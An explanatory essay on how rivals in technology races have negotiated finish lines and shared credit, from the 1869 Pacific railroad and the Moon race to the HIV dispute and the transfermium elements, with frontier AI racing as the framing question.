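# Negotiated milestones in technology races: the human genome, other cases and frontier AI

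## Races, finish lines and milestones

A technology race is a contest in which two or more teams work towards the same or a similar result, and each expects to gain by getting there first. The teams may be laboratories, companies or governments. The finish line is the result that the rivals or their audience treat as winning. Rivals sometimes disagree about where that line is, and a few have settled the matter by negotiation. The public project and the private company sequencing the human genome did so before their joint announcement in June 2000. A negotiated milestone is a result that rivals agree to recognise in this way. Whether a similar agreement could slow the companies now competing to build the most capable AI systems depends on what such agreements change, which depends on why the rivals are hurrying.

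### Priority and racing pressure

Competitors can move fast without being in a race. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares inferring a race from speed to watching chess champions play aggressively and concluding that they must be in a tournament. Grace's test for an arms race is whether going fast is good for the one who does it, even on purely selfish grounds. Racing pressure is the incentive to go faster, or to take less care, because a rival may finish first. Its strength depends on how much better it is to win than to lose.

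In science, much of the prize is priority, the recognition for having done something first. Vale and Hyman, in *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, divide the process of establishing it into two steps. A scientist discloses a discovery, and other scientists then validate it by checking, repeating and building on it. Priority depends on what other scientists cite and say at meetings, sometimes years later, and no office decides it under written rules, as a patent office does when it grants or refuses a patent. Rivals can therefore agree on how to share the credit, but other scientists may still divide it differently.

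Traditionally, whoever solves a scientific problem first collects the reward at the expense of everyone else working on it, however close they were. The philosopher Michael Strevens describes this priority rule in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) and defends it, arguing that it spreads researchers across competing projects in a way that benefits society.

In practice the loser does better than the rule suggests, at least in structural biology, where teams work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) identifies 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 from the records of the Protein Data Bank, the field's shared archive. A team deposits its structure there shortly after submitting a paper, and the data stay hidden until about the time of publication, usually two to six months later. If a second team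 deposits a structure of the same molecule during those months, the two have been racing, often without knowing it. The losing paper received 21 percent fewer citations than the winning one, or 44 percent of the pair's total, and Hill and Stein call the winner's extra credit the priority premium.

Scientists in the field greatly overestimated both the penalty for coming second and the risk of it. In a survey of 822 structural biologists, the average respondent predicted a 59 percent citation penalty and a 27 percent chance of being beaten between submission and publication. The archive's records showed that this happened 3 percent of the time. People act on the penalty they expect, so the pressure to race in this field may well be stronger than the real rewards justify.

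There is also evidence that the pressure does damage. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), another study of the same archive, found that the structures that looked most promising beforehand attracted more competition, and that teams finished them faster and to a lower standard. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depend less on publication and priority, which points to the race as the cause, rather than promising proteins being harder to do well. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of improving the poor structures at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971.

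### Contested finish lines

Everyone who works on protein structures knows what a finished one is. In many technology races, though, the finish line is contested because the rivals measure it differently, it moves during the race, or nobody ever specified it.

In July 2021, Richard Branson rode a Virgin Galactic space plane to a height of about 53 miles, nine days before Jeff Bezos was due to fly on a rocket built by his own company, Blue Origin. The broadcaster DW reported that Branson had won, but also that Blue Origin thought he had not flown high enough. NASA and the US aviation regulator place the edge of space at 50 miles, while Blue Origin preferred the Kármán line, at 62 miles. Each company favoured a boundary that its own craft could cross, and neither needed the other's consent to declare itself first.

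Quantum computing is an example of a moving finish line. A quantum computer works with qubits, which exploit the physics of very small systems, and for years the field's goal was to show one performing a task beyond any ordinary ("classical") computer. Researchers called this quantum supremacy and later quantum advantage. In 2019 Google announced that its 53-qubit processor, Sycamore, had achieved it. The task was to run a random sequence of quantum operations and return strings of 0s and 1s in the right proportions. It has almost no practical use, but Google estimated that a leading supercomputer would need 10,000 years to do it. IBM, which also builds quantum computers, replied in *On "quantum supremacy"* that a classical machine making full use of its disk storage could do it in 2.5 days, and that Google had therefore not met the threshold.

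IBM's figure was only an estimate. Five years later, a team at the University of Science and Technology of China carried out the simulation on 1,432 graphics processors and, as it reported in *Leapfrogging Sycamore* (2024), finished seven times faster than Sycamore had. Whether Google then lost what it had won in 2019 depends on how a win is defined. One of the conditions that a demonstration should meet, according to Hangleiter (2026) in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, is that no classical machine can solve the task "at the time". By that definition, a later simulation doesn't undo an earlier win. Every win would be provisional if those three words were dropped, because classical computers and the methods for programming them keep improving.

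Hangleiter thinks the field has achieved quantum advantage, mainly because nobody has simulated the larger experiments that followed Google's. When he informally polled other quantum researchers, fewer than half agreed, partly because the audience has been adding conditions. The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Advantage Has Likely Been Achieved* describes a "shifting bar", with demonstrations now also expected to be verifiable and, ideally, economically valuable. Those are sensible next goals, but Google was not aiming at them in 2019.

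Nobody has defined a finish line for AI. The frontier AI developers are the companies building the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. The US government's AI Action Plan of 2025 treats their work as a race for global dominance. Yet Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, point out that it has no equivalent of a flag on the Moon. They note that the companies trade places on the leaderboards from month to month, and that whatever one of them discovers soon reaches the others. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) describes the industry's goal as AI that is smarter than people, and adds that no two companies define "smart" in the same way. This goal is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which roughly means AI that matches people across most mental work. There is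 no agreed test for AGI, and its meaning has been in dispute for years.

The pressure to compete remains even without a finish line. Arbel and Tokson think the whole idea of a race is mistaken, but they argue that believing in one can create it, because each side sees the other's spending as proof that the contest is real.

### What an agreement can fix

A negotiated milestone can settle what counts as success, when the rivals announce it, how they divide the credit, and who gets access to the results, though few agreements settle all four. The rivals often need a broker to arrange the terms, which can be a person or organization that is outside the rivalry or that both sides trust.

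In 1858 the issue was how to divide credit for the theory of natural selection. Alfred Russel Wallace, working in what is now Indonesia, sent Charles Darwin an essay setting out the theory, which Darwin had developed years before but never published. Darwin was inclined to hold back his own work in Wallace's favour. Two of his friends, the botanist Joseph Hooker and the geologist Charles Lyell, instead sent papers by both men to the Linnean Society in London. In their covering letter, *From J. D. Hooker and Charles Lyell to the Linnean Society*, they wrote that both could "fairly claim the merit of being original thinkers". They arranged the papers by date, which put Darwin's first.

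This negotiation was lopsided. Both brokers were close to Darwin, and Wallace, who was months away by post, learned of the joint reading only after it had happened. The arrangement also did not settle how others would assign credit. As Vale and Hyman note, people came to associate the theory mostly with Darwin because of the mass of evidence in *On the Origin of Species*, and Wallace was among those who thought this right.

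At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, the agreement was about timing. In 2012 two large teams, ATLAS and CMS, were searching for the Higgs boson with separate detectors. In mid-June, when both had promising signals, their leaders, Fabiola Gianotti and Joe Incandela, went to the laboratory's director-general, Rolf Heuer. Gianotti and Incandela wrote in an account for CERN that only the three of them knew both sets of results over the next few weeks. CERN's governing council decided that any news should come out at CERN, and on 4 July the teams presented their findings at one seminar. Each showed a signal of 5 sigma, the level of statistical confidence at which particle physicists claim a discovery. Because they shared a date, neither team had a reason to rush out a result early, and both kept checking theirs until a few days before the seminar.

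Access to results was the main obstacle for the Protein Data Bank. Protein structures are expensive to obtain and cheap to copy, so the scientists who produced them were unusually secretive. As Hill and Stein describe it, the archive compromised by requiring scientists to share their data when they published, but not before. Everyone could then build on the result, while the team that had paid for it kept its lead until publication.

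Quantum researchers have recently been trying to establish a shared definition of success. IBM's *Quantum Advantage Tracker* is a public list on which anyone can enter a claim that a quantum computer has beaten classical methods, and anyone else can try to overturn it. In October 2025 the start-up BlueQubit reported that a quantum machine had solved a problem in about two hours, and estimated that its classical method would need 3.2 million years. By February 2026 new classical methods were solving BlueQubit's problems in anywhere from a few seconds to an hour. The tracker gives rivals one place to test a claim, though it is a looser arrangement than a treaty between them.

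A negotiated milestone lets rivals continue their work but changes what they can expect when it succeeds. It is easy to confuse with a prize competition, a merger or a moratorium. In a prize competition, a sponsor sets the target and the reward in advance, and contestants can only accept or decline the terms. Darwin and Wallace had no such sponsor. A merger turns the rivals into one team, whereas ATLAS and CMS stayed separate and did not see each other's data. A moratorium stops some or all of the work for a time.

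### When cutting corners pays

A small calculation shows why the division of the prize matters so much. Suppose that a team can raise its chance of winning by 10 percentage points if it cuts corners, say by skipping some checks, and that doing so costs it 5 units in expected damage and repairs. The prize is worth 100 units in all. What the team gains by cutting corners is the extra chance of winning multiplied by the difference between winning and losing:

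gain = 0.10 × (winner's share − loser's share)

If the winner takes 100 and the loser nothing, the gain from cutting corners is 10. That exceeds the cost of 5, so cutting corners is worthwhile. If the rivals have agreed to split the prize 60 to 40, the difference between winning and losing is only 20 and the gain is 2, so cutting corners is not worthwhile. The gain equals the cost when the split is 75 to 25. The team's starting chance of winning does not affect these results.

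The rival has the same incentive to cut corners. In the winner-takes-all version, two evenly matched teams can each expect 50 units on average if both are careful. If only one cuts corners, it can expect 55. If both do, the advantages cancel and each can expect 45, which is worse than if both had been careful. The teams could promise each other to be careful, but each would have to check that the other was keeping the promise. The 60-to-40 split needs no such checks, because it removes the incentive to cut corners. However, both teams must believe during the race that the winner will hand over the loser's share.

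Citation figures from structural biology illustrate the range. Hill and Stein measured a split of about 56 to 44, which would put the gain at 1.2. The surveyed scientists expected a split nearer 71 to 29, which would put it at 4.2, just short of the cost. These numbers are only illustrative, because citations are only part of what a scientist races for, and researchers have built much fuller models of racing since 2013. A narrower gap also has a drawback. Hill and Stein point out that steep rewards for finishing first encourage intense effort on the hardest problems, and a team that will get nearly as much for coming second has less reason to make that effort.

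Agreeing on a definition does not by itself reduce the incentive to cut corners. If two rivals settle exactly what counts as winning but the prize is still split 100 to 0, the gain from cutting corners is still 10 and the loss is still 5. They may argue less afterwards about who won, which is useful, but they have the same reason to hurry. The quantum tracker, for example, gives researchers a common test but does not divide credit among them, so companies still have a strong reason to want to pass it first. In July 2026 IBM announced three papers by its own researchers and partners as demonstrations of quantum advantage, while the tracker was still open to anyone who could find a faster classical method.

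## 1869 and 1961: the Pacific railroad and the Moon

A clear finish line may calm rivals who are hurrying partly because nobody knows where the race ends, but two American cases suggest that this depends on what happens to the prize. The companies that built the first railroad across the western United States raced for years towards a meeting point that nobody had fixed, and stopped grading past each other within days of fixing one. In the race to the Moon, the US government chose a very clear finish line in order to go faster.

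### Paid by the mile

In 1862 the US government backed two companies to build the line, the Union Pacific west from the Missouri River and the Central Pacific east from California. The Pacific Railway Act (*An Act To aid in the construction of a railroad*) granted a company ten square miles of public land for each mile of track it built. It also provided a loan in government bonds of $16,000 a mile, rising to $32,000 between the Rocky Mountains and the Sierra Nevada and $48,000 in the mountains. Two years later Congress doubled the land grant to 20 square miles per mile of track.

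The 1864 law also let the companies get the money earlier. It dropped the original requirement that the Treasury hold back 15 or 25 percent of the bonds, depending on the stretch, until the whole line was complete. In the mountain region, it let the companies collect up to two thirds of the bonds for a stretch once they had graded it (prepared the ground for track), although the advance could not exceed two thirds of the value of the work.

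The first law had set the meeting place at the border between California and Nevada, but whichever company got there first could keep building until it met the other. In 1864 Congress limited the Central Pacific to 150 miles beyond the border. In 1866, after lobbying by Collis Huntington of the Central Pacific, Congress removed the limit. Each company could now build until its line could "meet and connect" with the other's, and could work up to 300 miles ahead of its finished track where the terrain required it.

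The omission may have been deliberate. The National Park Service's *Golden Spike Cultural Landscape Report* quotes Senator John Sherman telling the Senate in 1869 that the meeting point had been "left undetermined in order to induce each road to hasten". But Sherman was speaking after the race had got out of hand, and the historian Robert Utley, in *The Dash to Promontory*, leaves open whether the omission was an accident. Either way, whenever one company gained a mile, the other lost the land and bonds that came with it.

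The subsidy wasn't the only reason to hurry. Utley thinks the trade of Ogden and Salt Lake City mattered most, because the railroad that reached them first could carry the whole region's business in its own direction. Both companies were also paying interest on money tied up in unfinished track, and the Central Pacific needed cheap, level miles to make up for the very expensive ones over the Sierra Nevada. The law gave the companies until 1875 to finish.

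### Two grades side by side

By 1868 both companies had graders working far ahead of the rails, and when the crews met in Utah they kept going past each other. The National Park Service's *Parallel Grading* gives the distance as 250 miles, while the National Archives' *Union Pacific RR* gives it as 100. The work was patchy, with some crews leapfrogging others, which may partly explain the difference. Utley estimates that the companies wasted about $1 million on 200 miles of grade that neither ever used.

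That is roughly $5,000 a mile, while each finished mile there brought a loan of $32,000 as well as the land. A stronger claim to the route was worth losing some of the grading.

The danger was greatest in the Promontory Mountains, north of the Great Salt Lake, where the two grades climbed the same slope almost side by side. According to a newspaper correspondent whom Utley quotes, the Central Pacific's blasters at first gave the Union Pacific's men no warning before lighting a fuse. The Union Pacific's foreman responded by setting off a large charge of nitroglycerine without warning the Central Pacific's men. The two foremen then quickly agreed to notify each other. Elsewhere on the slope, four Union Pacific workers were packing black powder into a crevice with iron bars when a spark set it off, killing one and badly injuring the other three.

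Blasting through rock was dangerous even without a rival nearby, so it is hard to say how many such accidents were due to the race. Its effect on the quality of construction is easier to see. Halfway up the slope, the Central Pacific was filling a deep gorge with earth, which took 500 men and 250 teams of horses about two months. The Union Pacific did not have time for that, so it built a timber trestle about 150 feet away, 400 feet long and 85 feet high. One reporter called it flimsy, and Charles Crocker of the Central Pacific wrote to Huntington that his company would not attempt to run trains over it. Crocker was hardly neutral, but the Union Pacific's own track-laying contractor described the trestle as temporary.

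### The agreement of April 1869

Officials had already tried to name a meeting point. In early 1867 the Interior Secretary, Orville Browning, told the House of Representatives he assumed the lines would meet 78.295 miles east of Salt Lake City, or wherever would give the companies equal amounts in bonds. According to the National Park Service, his assumption had no legal force and neither company wanted an equal amount. In October 1868 Browning approved a Central Pacific map that took the company's line well into territory the Union Pacific was about to reach. The Union Pacific built through that territory anyway, on its own route, which in places ran within a mile of the approved one.

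Direct talks did no better at first. In January 1869 Grenville Dodge, the Union Pacific's chief engineer, and Congressman Oakes Ames, an ally of the company, proposed meeting halfway between the two ends of track. Huntington answered "I'll see you damned first", according to PBS. He had reason to hold out, because the Treasury was willing to fund his claim. The National Park Service's *The Great Railroad Race* recounts that by 4 March, when Ulysses Grant became president, it had given him $1.4 million in bonds for the disputed line. The Central Pacific had done very little work on the eastern part of that line.

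Over the next few weeks, the likely result of having no deal changed. Grant called Dodge to the White House and told him that if the companies could not agree on a junction, Congress would choose one for them. Dodge and his counterpart at the Central Pacific, Samuel Montague, then settled on Promontory Summit. This outraged the Union Pacific's president, Oliver Ames, whose company had already sold bonds on the assumption that it would build farther west. On 15 March the House voted 99 to 32 for a resolution to protect the government's interests in the Union Pacific, according to Voteview's *41st Congress > House > Vote 18*. The press was also looking into the railroad business, and PBS describes a government examination as a threat that could have ruined both companies.

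The Senate was debating the resolution when Dodge and Huntington met in Washington on the evening of 8 April. They argued through the night and reached a settlement late the next day. The companies would share a terminus within eight miles west of Ogden. The Union Pacific would continue building to Promontory Summit, 56 miles west of Ogden, where the rails would join. The Central Pacific would then buy the track between Promontory and the terminus at cost and receive the bonds and land that went with it. It would also pay half of what the Union Pacific had spent on grading between Promontory and Monument Point, farther west.

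The agreement defined the finish line and divided the prize. It also gave both companies access to the trade they had been trying to deny each other. The bargaining was still rough. Huntington had reportedly warned that if the Union Pacific refused to sell, the Central Pacific would lay its own track to Ogden.

The resolution became law on 10 April. Senator Jacob Howard, who introduced the companies' terms, said the Senate's discussions seemed to have persuaded them that they needed to agree. Congress had not brokered those terms, but it controlled the subsidy and could have imposed worse ones. It also added conditions. A board of up to five people with no interest in either railroad would inspect both. The president was to hold back enough bonds to ensure that each company finished its line to a first-class standard. This restored a version of the safeguard dropped in 1864. The Attorney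 General was to investigate whether the companies had paid illegal dividends or forfeited their charters. Congress did not fix the exact terminus, northwest of Ogden station, until May 1870.

The duplicate grading stopped almost at once. The Union Pacific halted work west of the summit on 11 April, and three days later the Central Pacific halted its own east of Blue Creek, at the foot of the eastern slope. The companies and Congress had made the money depend on the meeting point, so any grading beyond it would have earned nothing. The precision of the meeting point cannot be the whole explanation, because Browning's 1867 figure was precise to a thousandth of a mile and had no effect on anyone's behaviour.

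The companies still raced in some ways. The National Park Service quotes the historian George Kraus, who wrote that "competition had become a habit", and each company still wanted to reach the summit first. On 28 April the Central Pacific laid just over ten miles of track in a day. It had waited until too little distance remained for the Union Pacific to beat the record. The companies had also set the ceremony for 8 May, and the Union Pacific worked its crews night and day to try to meet that date.

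The Union Pacific's contractors built the trestle in those same weeks. Leland Stanford, the Central Pacific's president, offered the Union Pacific the use of his company's finished earth embankment, but found no one at the railhead with authority to change the route. Huntington believed that the agreement required the Union Pacific to adopt the Central Pacific's line, but the contractors never received orders to do so. They completed the trestle, which few people trusted, on a stretch of railroad that the Union Pacific had already agreed to sell to the Central Pacific. The ceremony finally took place on 10 May, and the two companies settled on a joint programme five minutes before it was due to start.

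### Choosing the Moon

On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. The Soviet Union had already launched the first satellite, so it had beaten the United States to both milestones that the public recognised. Eight days later Kennedy (1961), in *Memorandum for Vice President*, asked Lyndon Johnson whether the country had a chance of beating the Soviets by putting a laboratory in space, flying around the Moon, landing a rocket on it, or sending a man there and back. He also asked whether any other programme promised "dramatic results in which we could win".

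Two of the replies went through the list and gave the odds. One is by Hugh Dryden, the deputy head of the US space agency, NASA: Dryden, in *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*, set out the points he used with Johnson. The other came from Wernher von Braun, who had led the development of Germany's V-2 rocket and now ran NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, though he was giving a personal view. Their assessments, including those of von Braun (1961), in *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States*, were similar:

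| Possible goal | Dryden | von Braun |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory in orbit | No chance | Not a good chance |
| Instruments landed softly on the Moon | The Soviets could already do it | A sporting chance |
| A crew sent around the Moon | A chance, by 1966 | A sporting chance, in 1965 or 1966 |
| A crew landed on the Moon and returned | A chance, in 1967 | An excellent chance, in 1967 or 1968 |

Von Braun thought the Americans had the best odds of beating the Soviets at the hardest goal, a Moon landing. A nearer goal would have favoured the Soviets, who led in existing rockets. That lead would count for much less in a race to land on the Moon, because a landing needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as anything the Soviets had flown. The Americans had no such rocket, but the Soviets probably didn't either.

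The choice also depended on what would impress the audience. Dryden pointed out that the United States was already ahead in weather and communications satellites, as did Johnson (1961) in *Evaluation of Space Program*. Dryden thought these satellites would directly benefit people throughout the world, but conceded that they were less dramatic than sending people into space. Johnson wanted prestige, because he expected other countries to align with whichever power looked like the eventual winner.

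Kennedy announced the goal to Congress on 25 May, according to The Planetary Society's *Considering a Moon Shot*. The Soviet Union had no part in choosing it, and its leaders did not formally commit to landing a cosmonaut on the Moon until August 1964. The United States picked this finish line because it thought it could get there first, much as Virgin Galactic and Blue Origin would later each favour a definition of the edge of space that suited them, but the rest of the world came to accept the American choice.

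Nobody in these documents expected a clear goal to relieve the pressure to hurry. Von Braun told Johnson that the best way to go faster was to pick a few goals, "the fewer the better", and give them the highest national priority. Senator Sherman had said that Congress left the railroads' meeting point open to make the companies hurry, and von Braun wanted a fixed target for the same purpose. Both methods can work because the reward in each case went to whoever moved faster.

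NASA's revised estimate for its existing ten-year programme, which had aimed at a landing between 1970 and 1975, was $22.3 billion. Dryden estimated that aiming for 1967 would cost $33.7 billion over the same ten years, and said the increase was mostly due to doing the work in less time.

Von Braun also saw ways a race might affect safety. He thought the Soviets could send one man around the Moon as early as 1962 or 1963 if they were willing to do without an emergency return system that NASA considered mandatory. He advised the United States against simply lengthening the working day, because tired engineers make mistakes, and against a third shift in research and development. Yet in the same letter he called for "an all-out crash program" and ended by saying that the country could not win without measures it had so far accepted only in national emergencies. Johnson also asked for every practical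 precaution for the crews while urging a much faster programme.

### From a joint offer to a joint flight

On 20 September 1963 Kennedy asked the United Nations General Assembly why the first flight to the Moon should be a matter of national competition, and proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union explore making the journey together. A joint landing would have removed most of the reward for getting there first, roughly as the April 1869 agreement did in the railroad race.

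The Soviet government did not take up the offer, and no negotiation followed. Many members of Congress had voted for the programme to beat the Soviets, and Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without its consent. On 12 November Kennedy told NASA's administrator, James Webb, to develop proposals for cooperation with the Soviet Union, including on lunar landings. Kennedy was assassinated ten days later, and Johnson kept the goal of an American landing by the end of the decade. It is hard to know whether the offer would have succeeded if Kennedy had lived, since it still had no willing partner in Moscow and little support in Washington.

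Crew members died in both programmes in 1967. On 27 January a fire broke out in the Apollo 1 spacecraft during a rehearsal on the launch pad, killing Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee. The cabin was full of pure oxygen at high pressure and contained a lot of flammable material, and the crew could not open the inward-opening hatch in time. NASA's review board thought an electrical fault was the most likely source of the fire, and it criticised the design, the workmanship and the provisions for escape. Schedule pressure may have contributed. Gene Kranz, one of the flight directors, later recalled telling his staff that they had been too "gung ho" about the schedule and had ignored problems they saw every day. But NASA had also used pure oxygen in its earlier spacecraft, so haste does not explain everything that went wrong.

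The Soviet case looks more like a decision to fly too soon. Vladimir Komarov died on 24 April when the parachutes of Soyuz 1 failed during descent. He was the first person to fly a Soyuz, and all three uncrewed test attempts, made over the previous five months, had run into serious trouble. Participants' diaries and memoirs describe political pressure for a success in space that spring, though some of the more dramatic stories about the flight rest on weak evidence. The parachute fault was also a specific technical failure that delaying the launch would not necessarily have exposed.

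Despite the pressure, NASA flew no crews for about 20 months after the fire while it rebuilt the cabin with a hatch that opened outward and far less flammable material. It still met Kennedy's deadline, landing Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin on the Moon on 20 July 1969.

In May 1972 the two governments eventually agreed to fly together. Richard Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed an agreement that included a plan to dock an Apollo spacecraft with a Soyuz in orbit, which the crews carried out in July 1975. The United States had landed on the Moon almost three years before the agreement, so cooperating could no longer affect who got there first. Status still influenced the hardware. Earlier docking systems had paired an active craft with a passive one, so the engineers designed a mechanism in which either spacecraft could take the active role.

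## 1985 to 1997: shared credit for HIV and the heavy elements

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to fly together only after one of them had reached the Moon. Two scientific disputes of the 1980s and 1990s also ended in agreements made after the race, and both required rivals to share credit. The American and French governments decided who would count as the discoverers of the AIDS virus and how to split the income from a blood test. The international unions of chemists and physicists appointed a panel to rule on who had made the heaviest elements, and the panel published its criteria before ruling.

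### The virus and the blood test

In May 1983 Luc Montagnier and his colleagues at the Pasteur Institute in Paris published their first paper on a virus they called LAV. A year later Robert Gallo of the National Cancer Institute, part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), published four papers reporting that his laboratory had found the cause of AIDS, a virus he called HTLV-III. Both are now called HIV. The French had isolated it first, while Gallo based his claim to credit on showing that it caused AIDS and on growing enough of it for a blood test.

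Pasteur had also sent Gallo samples of LAV, in July and September 1983. Mikulas Popovic, who worked under Gallo, signed an undertaking not to use the September samples for industrial purposes without Pasteur's written consent. That autumn he grew one of them in permanent cell lines, which can go on producing virus. He then began a separate experiment which, by his and Gallo's account, pooled samples from ten patients and yielded HTLV-IIIb, the strain used in the American blood test. This chronology is from a US government inspector general and was printed in The Cancer Letter's *HHS 'Investigative Memorandum' Revives Controversy Over AIDS Virus, Royalties* (1994). Gallo's lawyer called the inspector general's memorandum "riddled with errors".

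The US patent office granted Gallo a patent on his test in May 1985, although Pasteur had applied more than four months before him and was still waiting. According to Time's *Medicine*, the tests brought in $5 million a year in royalties, and national pride and quite possibly a Nobel Prize were also at stake. In August Pasteur's representatives told the US health department that HTLV-IIIb was really the French virus, and threatened to sue unless Pasteur received an equal share of the credit and royalties. Pasteur sued for breach of contract in December. In April 1986 the patent office opened an "interference", its procedure for deciding which of two applicants made an invention first.

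### The settlement of 1987

Ronald Reagan and the French prime minister, Jacques Chirac, signed a settlement on 30 March 1987 and announced it the next day. The two institutions would share the patent, and each would give 80 percent of its royalties to a new international foundation for AIDS research, according to Reagan's remarks (Reagan Library, 1987). Pasteur dropped its lawsuit.

Under the agreement, Gallo and Montagnier would call themselves "co-discoverers" of the virus, according to *X. The Settlement (And Thereafter)*, a chapter from a later congressional investigation. They also agreed on a chronology of the research, which *Nature* published that April under both their names.

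The congressional investigators asked Robert Windom, a senior US health official, why the government had settled if its case was as strong as it claimed. Windom thought the French had got better terms than they deserved, but he admitted that the facts were "gray, not black and white". The settlement let both sides avoid a ruling on those facts by a court or the patent office. It came three years after Gallo's papers, so it could not have made either laboratory more careful in 1983 or 1984.

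The governments had also settled without establishing where Gallo's virus came from, though there was already evidence on this. In the summer of 1984 Gallo's laboratory had compared HTLV-IIIb with one of its cultures of the French virus and found them identical. That August Gallo told Montagnier that the French must have contaminated their cultures with a sample of his. A year later Malcolm Martin, another NIH scientist, told the health department that his experiments also showed the viruses were identical. An internal review had just found no evidence of outside material in Gallo's strain.

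### How the agreed story came apart

In November 1989 the *Chicago Tribune* published the reporter John Crewdson's 16-page investigation of Gallo's work, and NIH opened an inquiry three months later. In May 1991 Pasteur scientists published a paper in *Science* tracing HTLV-IIIb to one of the samples they had sent in September 1983. Within two weeks Gallo conceded this in a letter to *Nature* and attributed it to accidental contamination.

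The French had made a similar mistake. PBS's *How the discovery of HIV led to a transatlantic research war* reports that the sample they sent contained viruses from two patients, one of which had contaminated the other. This may help explain why the early comparisons were so confusing. PBS also notes that Gallo's laboratory had many HIV samples of its own, which counts against the idea that it needed to take the French one.

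The question of misconduct was harder to settle. An NIH office cleared Gallo in April 1992, but its successor office found him guilty that December. The successor office dropped its case in November 1993, after an appeals board exonerated Popovic.

The royalties came up again in June 1994, when the inspector general alleged that Gallo and Popovic had failed to tell the patent office about the French test. Before Gallo applied for the patent, government scientists had told him that the French test worked as well as his own. His lawyer, Joseph Onek, replied that the French test at that time had detected fewer than 20 percent of AIDS patients, compared with about 85 percent for Gallo's. Onek also argued that the origin of the virus did not matter, because Gallo had patented a test and a way of growing the virus, not the virus itself.

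Pasteur could not change the division of money on its own, because a motion needed six votes and the foundation's board had four French members and four Americans, including Gallo. Harold Varmus, the director of NIH, wrote on 8 June that the agreement needed no change, but he wrote again on 23 June to reopen the discussion. The Pharma Letter's *USA ups HIV royalties to Institut Pasteur* reports that NIH and Pasteur would keep the first 20 percent of the royalties. Of the rest, half would go to Pasteur, a quarter to NIH and a quarter to the foundation. The US government also acknowledged for the first time that Gallo had used a virus from Pasteur in developing his test.

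The division of credit changed more slowly. By 1988 the two men were on good enough terms to write an article together for *Scientific American*. In 2002, according to BBC Science Focus' *Who really discovered HIV?*, they publicly agreed that Montagnier's team had discovered HIV and that Gallo had first shown its role in AIDS. This was more informative than calling them co-discoverers, and it fitted the evidence better. But the Nobel committee, which was not a party to any of these agreements, honoured Montagnier and his colleague Françoise Barré-Sinoussi in 2008 for discovering HIV and left Gallo out.

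### Why a few atoms leave room for dispute

An atom's atomic number, the number of protons in its nucleus, determines which element it is. Physicists make the elements beyond number 100, fermium, by firing a beam of lighter nuclei at a heavy target, hoping that two nuclei will fuse. Most of the fused nuclei break up at once. A long experiment may produce only a few atoms, which often last for seconds or less, so the researchers have to identify them from the radiation they give off. Traces of lead in the target can produce misleadingly similar radiation.

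Alpha decay is usually better evidence of an atom's atomic number than spontaneous fission. An alpha particle carries away two protons, so an atom of element 104 that emits one becomes an atom of element 102. If researchers already know the properties of that product, they can use them to identify the parent atom. In spontaneous fission, the nucleus splits into fragments that are usually a poor guide to its atomic number.

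Two laboratories claimed to have discovered element 104, one at Dubna, near Moscow, and the other at Berkeley in California. Dubna announced the element in 1964 on the basis of spontaneous fission with a half-life (the time in which half the atoms decay) of 0.3 seconds. It later revised the half-life to 0.1 seconds, then 0.08, and finally 0.028 in 1985. Berkeley identified the element in 1969 from alpha decays that led to known forms of element 102. By 1985 a West German laboratory at Darmstadt had claimed elements 107, 108 and 109. The discoverers of an element customarily propose its name, so an element claimed by two laboratories could end up with two names.

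### The criteria

The unions of chemists (IUPAC) and physicists (IUPAP) had first tried to settle the matter in 1974. They appointed a committee of three Americans, three Soviets and three people from other countries to urge Berkeley and Dubna to repeat the experiments in front of each other's representatives, but the committee never met.

The second attempt began in 1985 and led to the Transfermium Working Group, a panel of nine scientists, none of them from the United States, the Soviet Union or West Germany. The panel spent about a week at each of the three laboratories. Its first task was to set criteria without ruling on any disputed claim. It showed the laboratories a draft and got their broad agreement before any of them knew who would benefit.

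The result is Wapstra (1991), *Criteria that must be satisfied for the discovery of a new chemical element*. It defines a discovery as an experimental demonstration, "beyond reasonable doubt", that a nucleus with a new atomic number has existed for at least 10⁻¹⁴ seconds (a hundredth of a trillionth of a second). A nucleus needs roughly that long to acquire the outer electrons that give an element its chemistry. The team does not have to establish the exact atomic number, as long as it differs from every number already known.

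A team must describe the nucleus it made, for example by its half-life or the energy of its alpha particles, and show that the nucleus belongs to a new element. A clear measurement of the atom's characteristic X-rays is enough to show that the element is new. Without it, the team needs a combination of evidence, such as a decay chain that ends in a known nucleus, or chemical behaviour specific to one element. The panel preferred that another laboratory reproduce every result by a different method, but it was willing to waive this if the data left no reasonable doubt and repeating the work would be unreasonably hard.

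The panel refused to turn all this into a checklist because it thought the right combination of evidence would vary from case to case. It saw no realistic way to decide except to have informed, neutral physicists and chemists study each claim. It also expected that, for some elements, no single laboratory would deserve all the credit. For these it would write a "discovery profile", which traced how confidence in the element had built up and what each laboratory had contributed.

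### The findings and Berkeley's objections

The panel consulted the laboratories on points of fact while preparing its rulings, but did not show them its conclusions in advance. The table gives the rulings on elements 104 to 109 from Wilkinson, Wapstra and colleagues (1993), *Discovery of the transfermium elements*, and the names IUPAC recommended in 1994 and those it adopted in 1997.

| Element | Credit for the discovery | Name in 1994 | Name in 1997 |
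|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | Berkeley and Dubna | Dubnium | Rutherfordium |
| 105 | Berkeley and Dubna | Joliotium | Dubnium |
| 106 | Berkeley, with Livermore | Rutherfordium | Seaborgium |
| 107 | Darmstadt; Dubna had probably made it earlier but had not proved it | Bohrium | Bohrium |
| 108 | Mainly Darmstadt, with some credit to Dubna | Hahnium | Hassium |
| 109 | Darmstadt | Meitnerium | Meitnerium |

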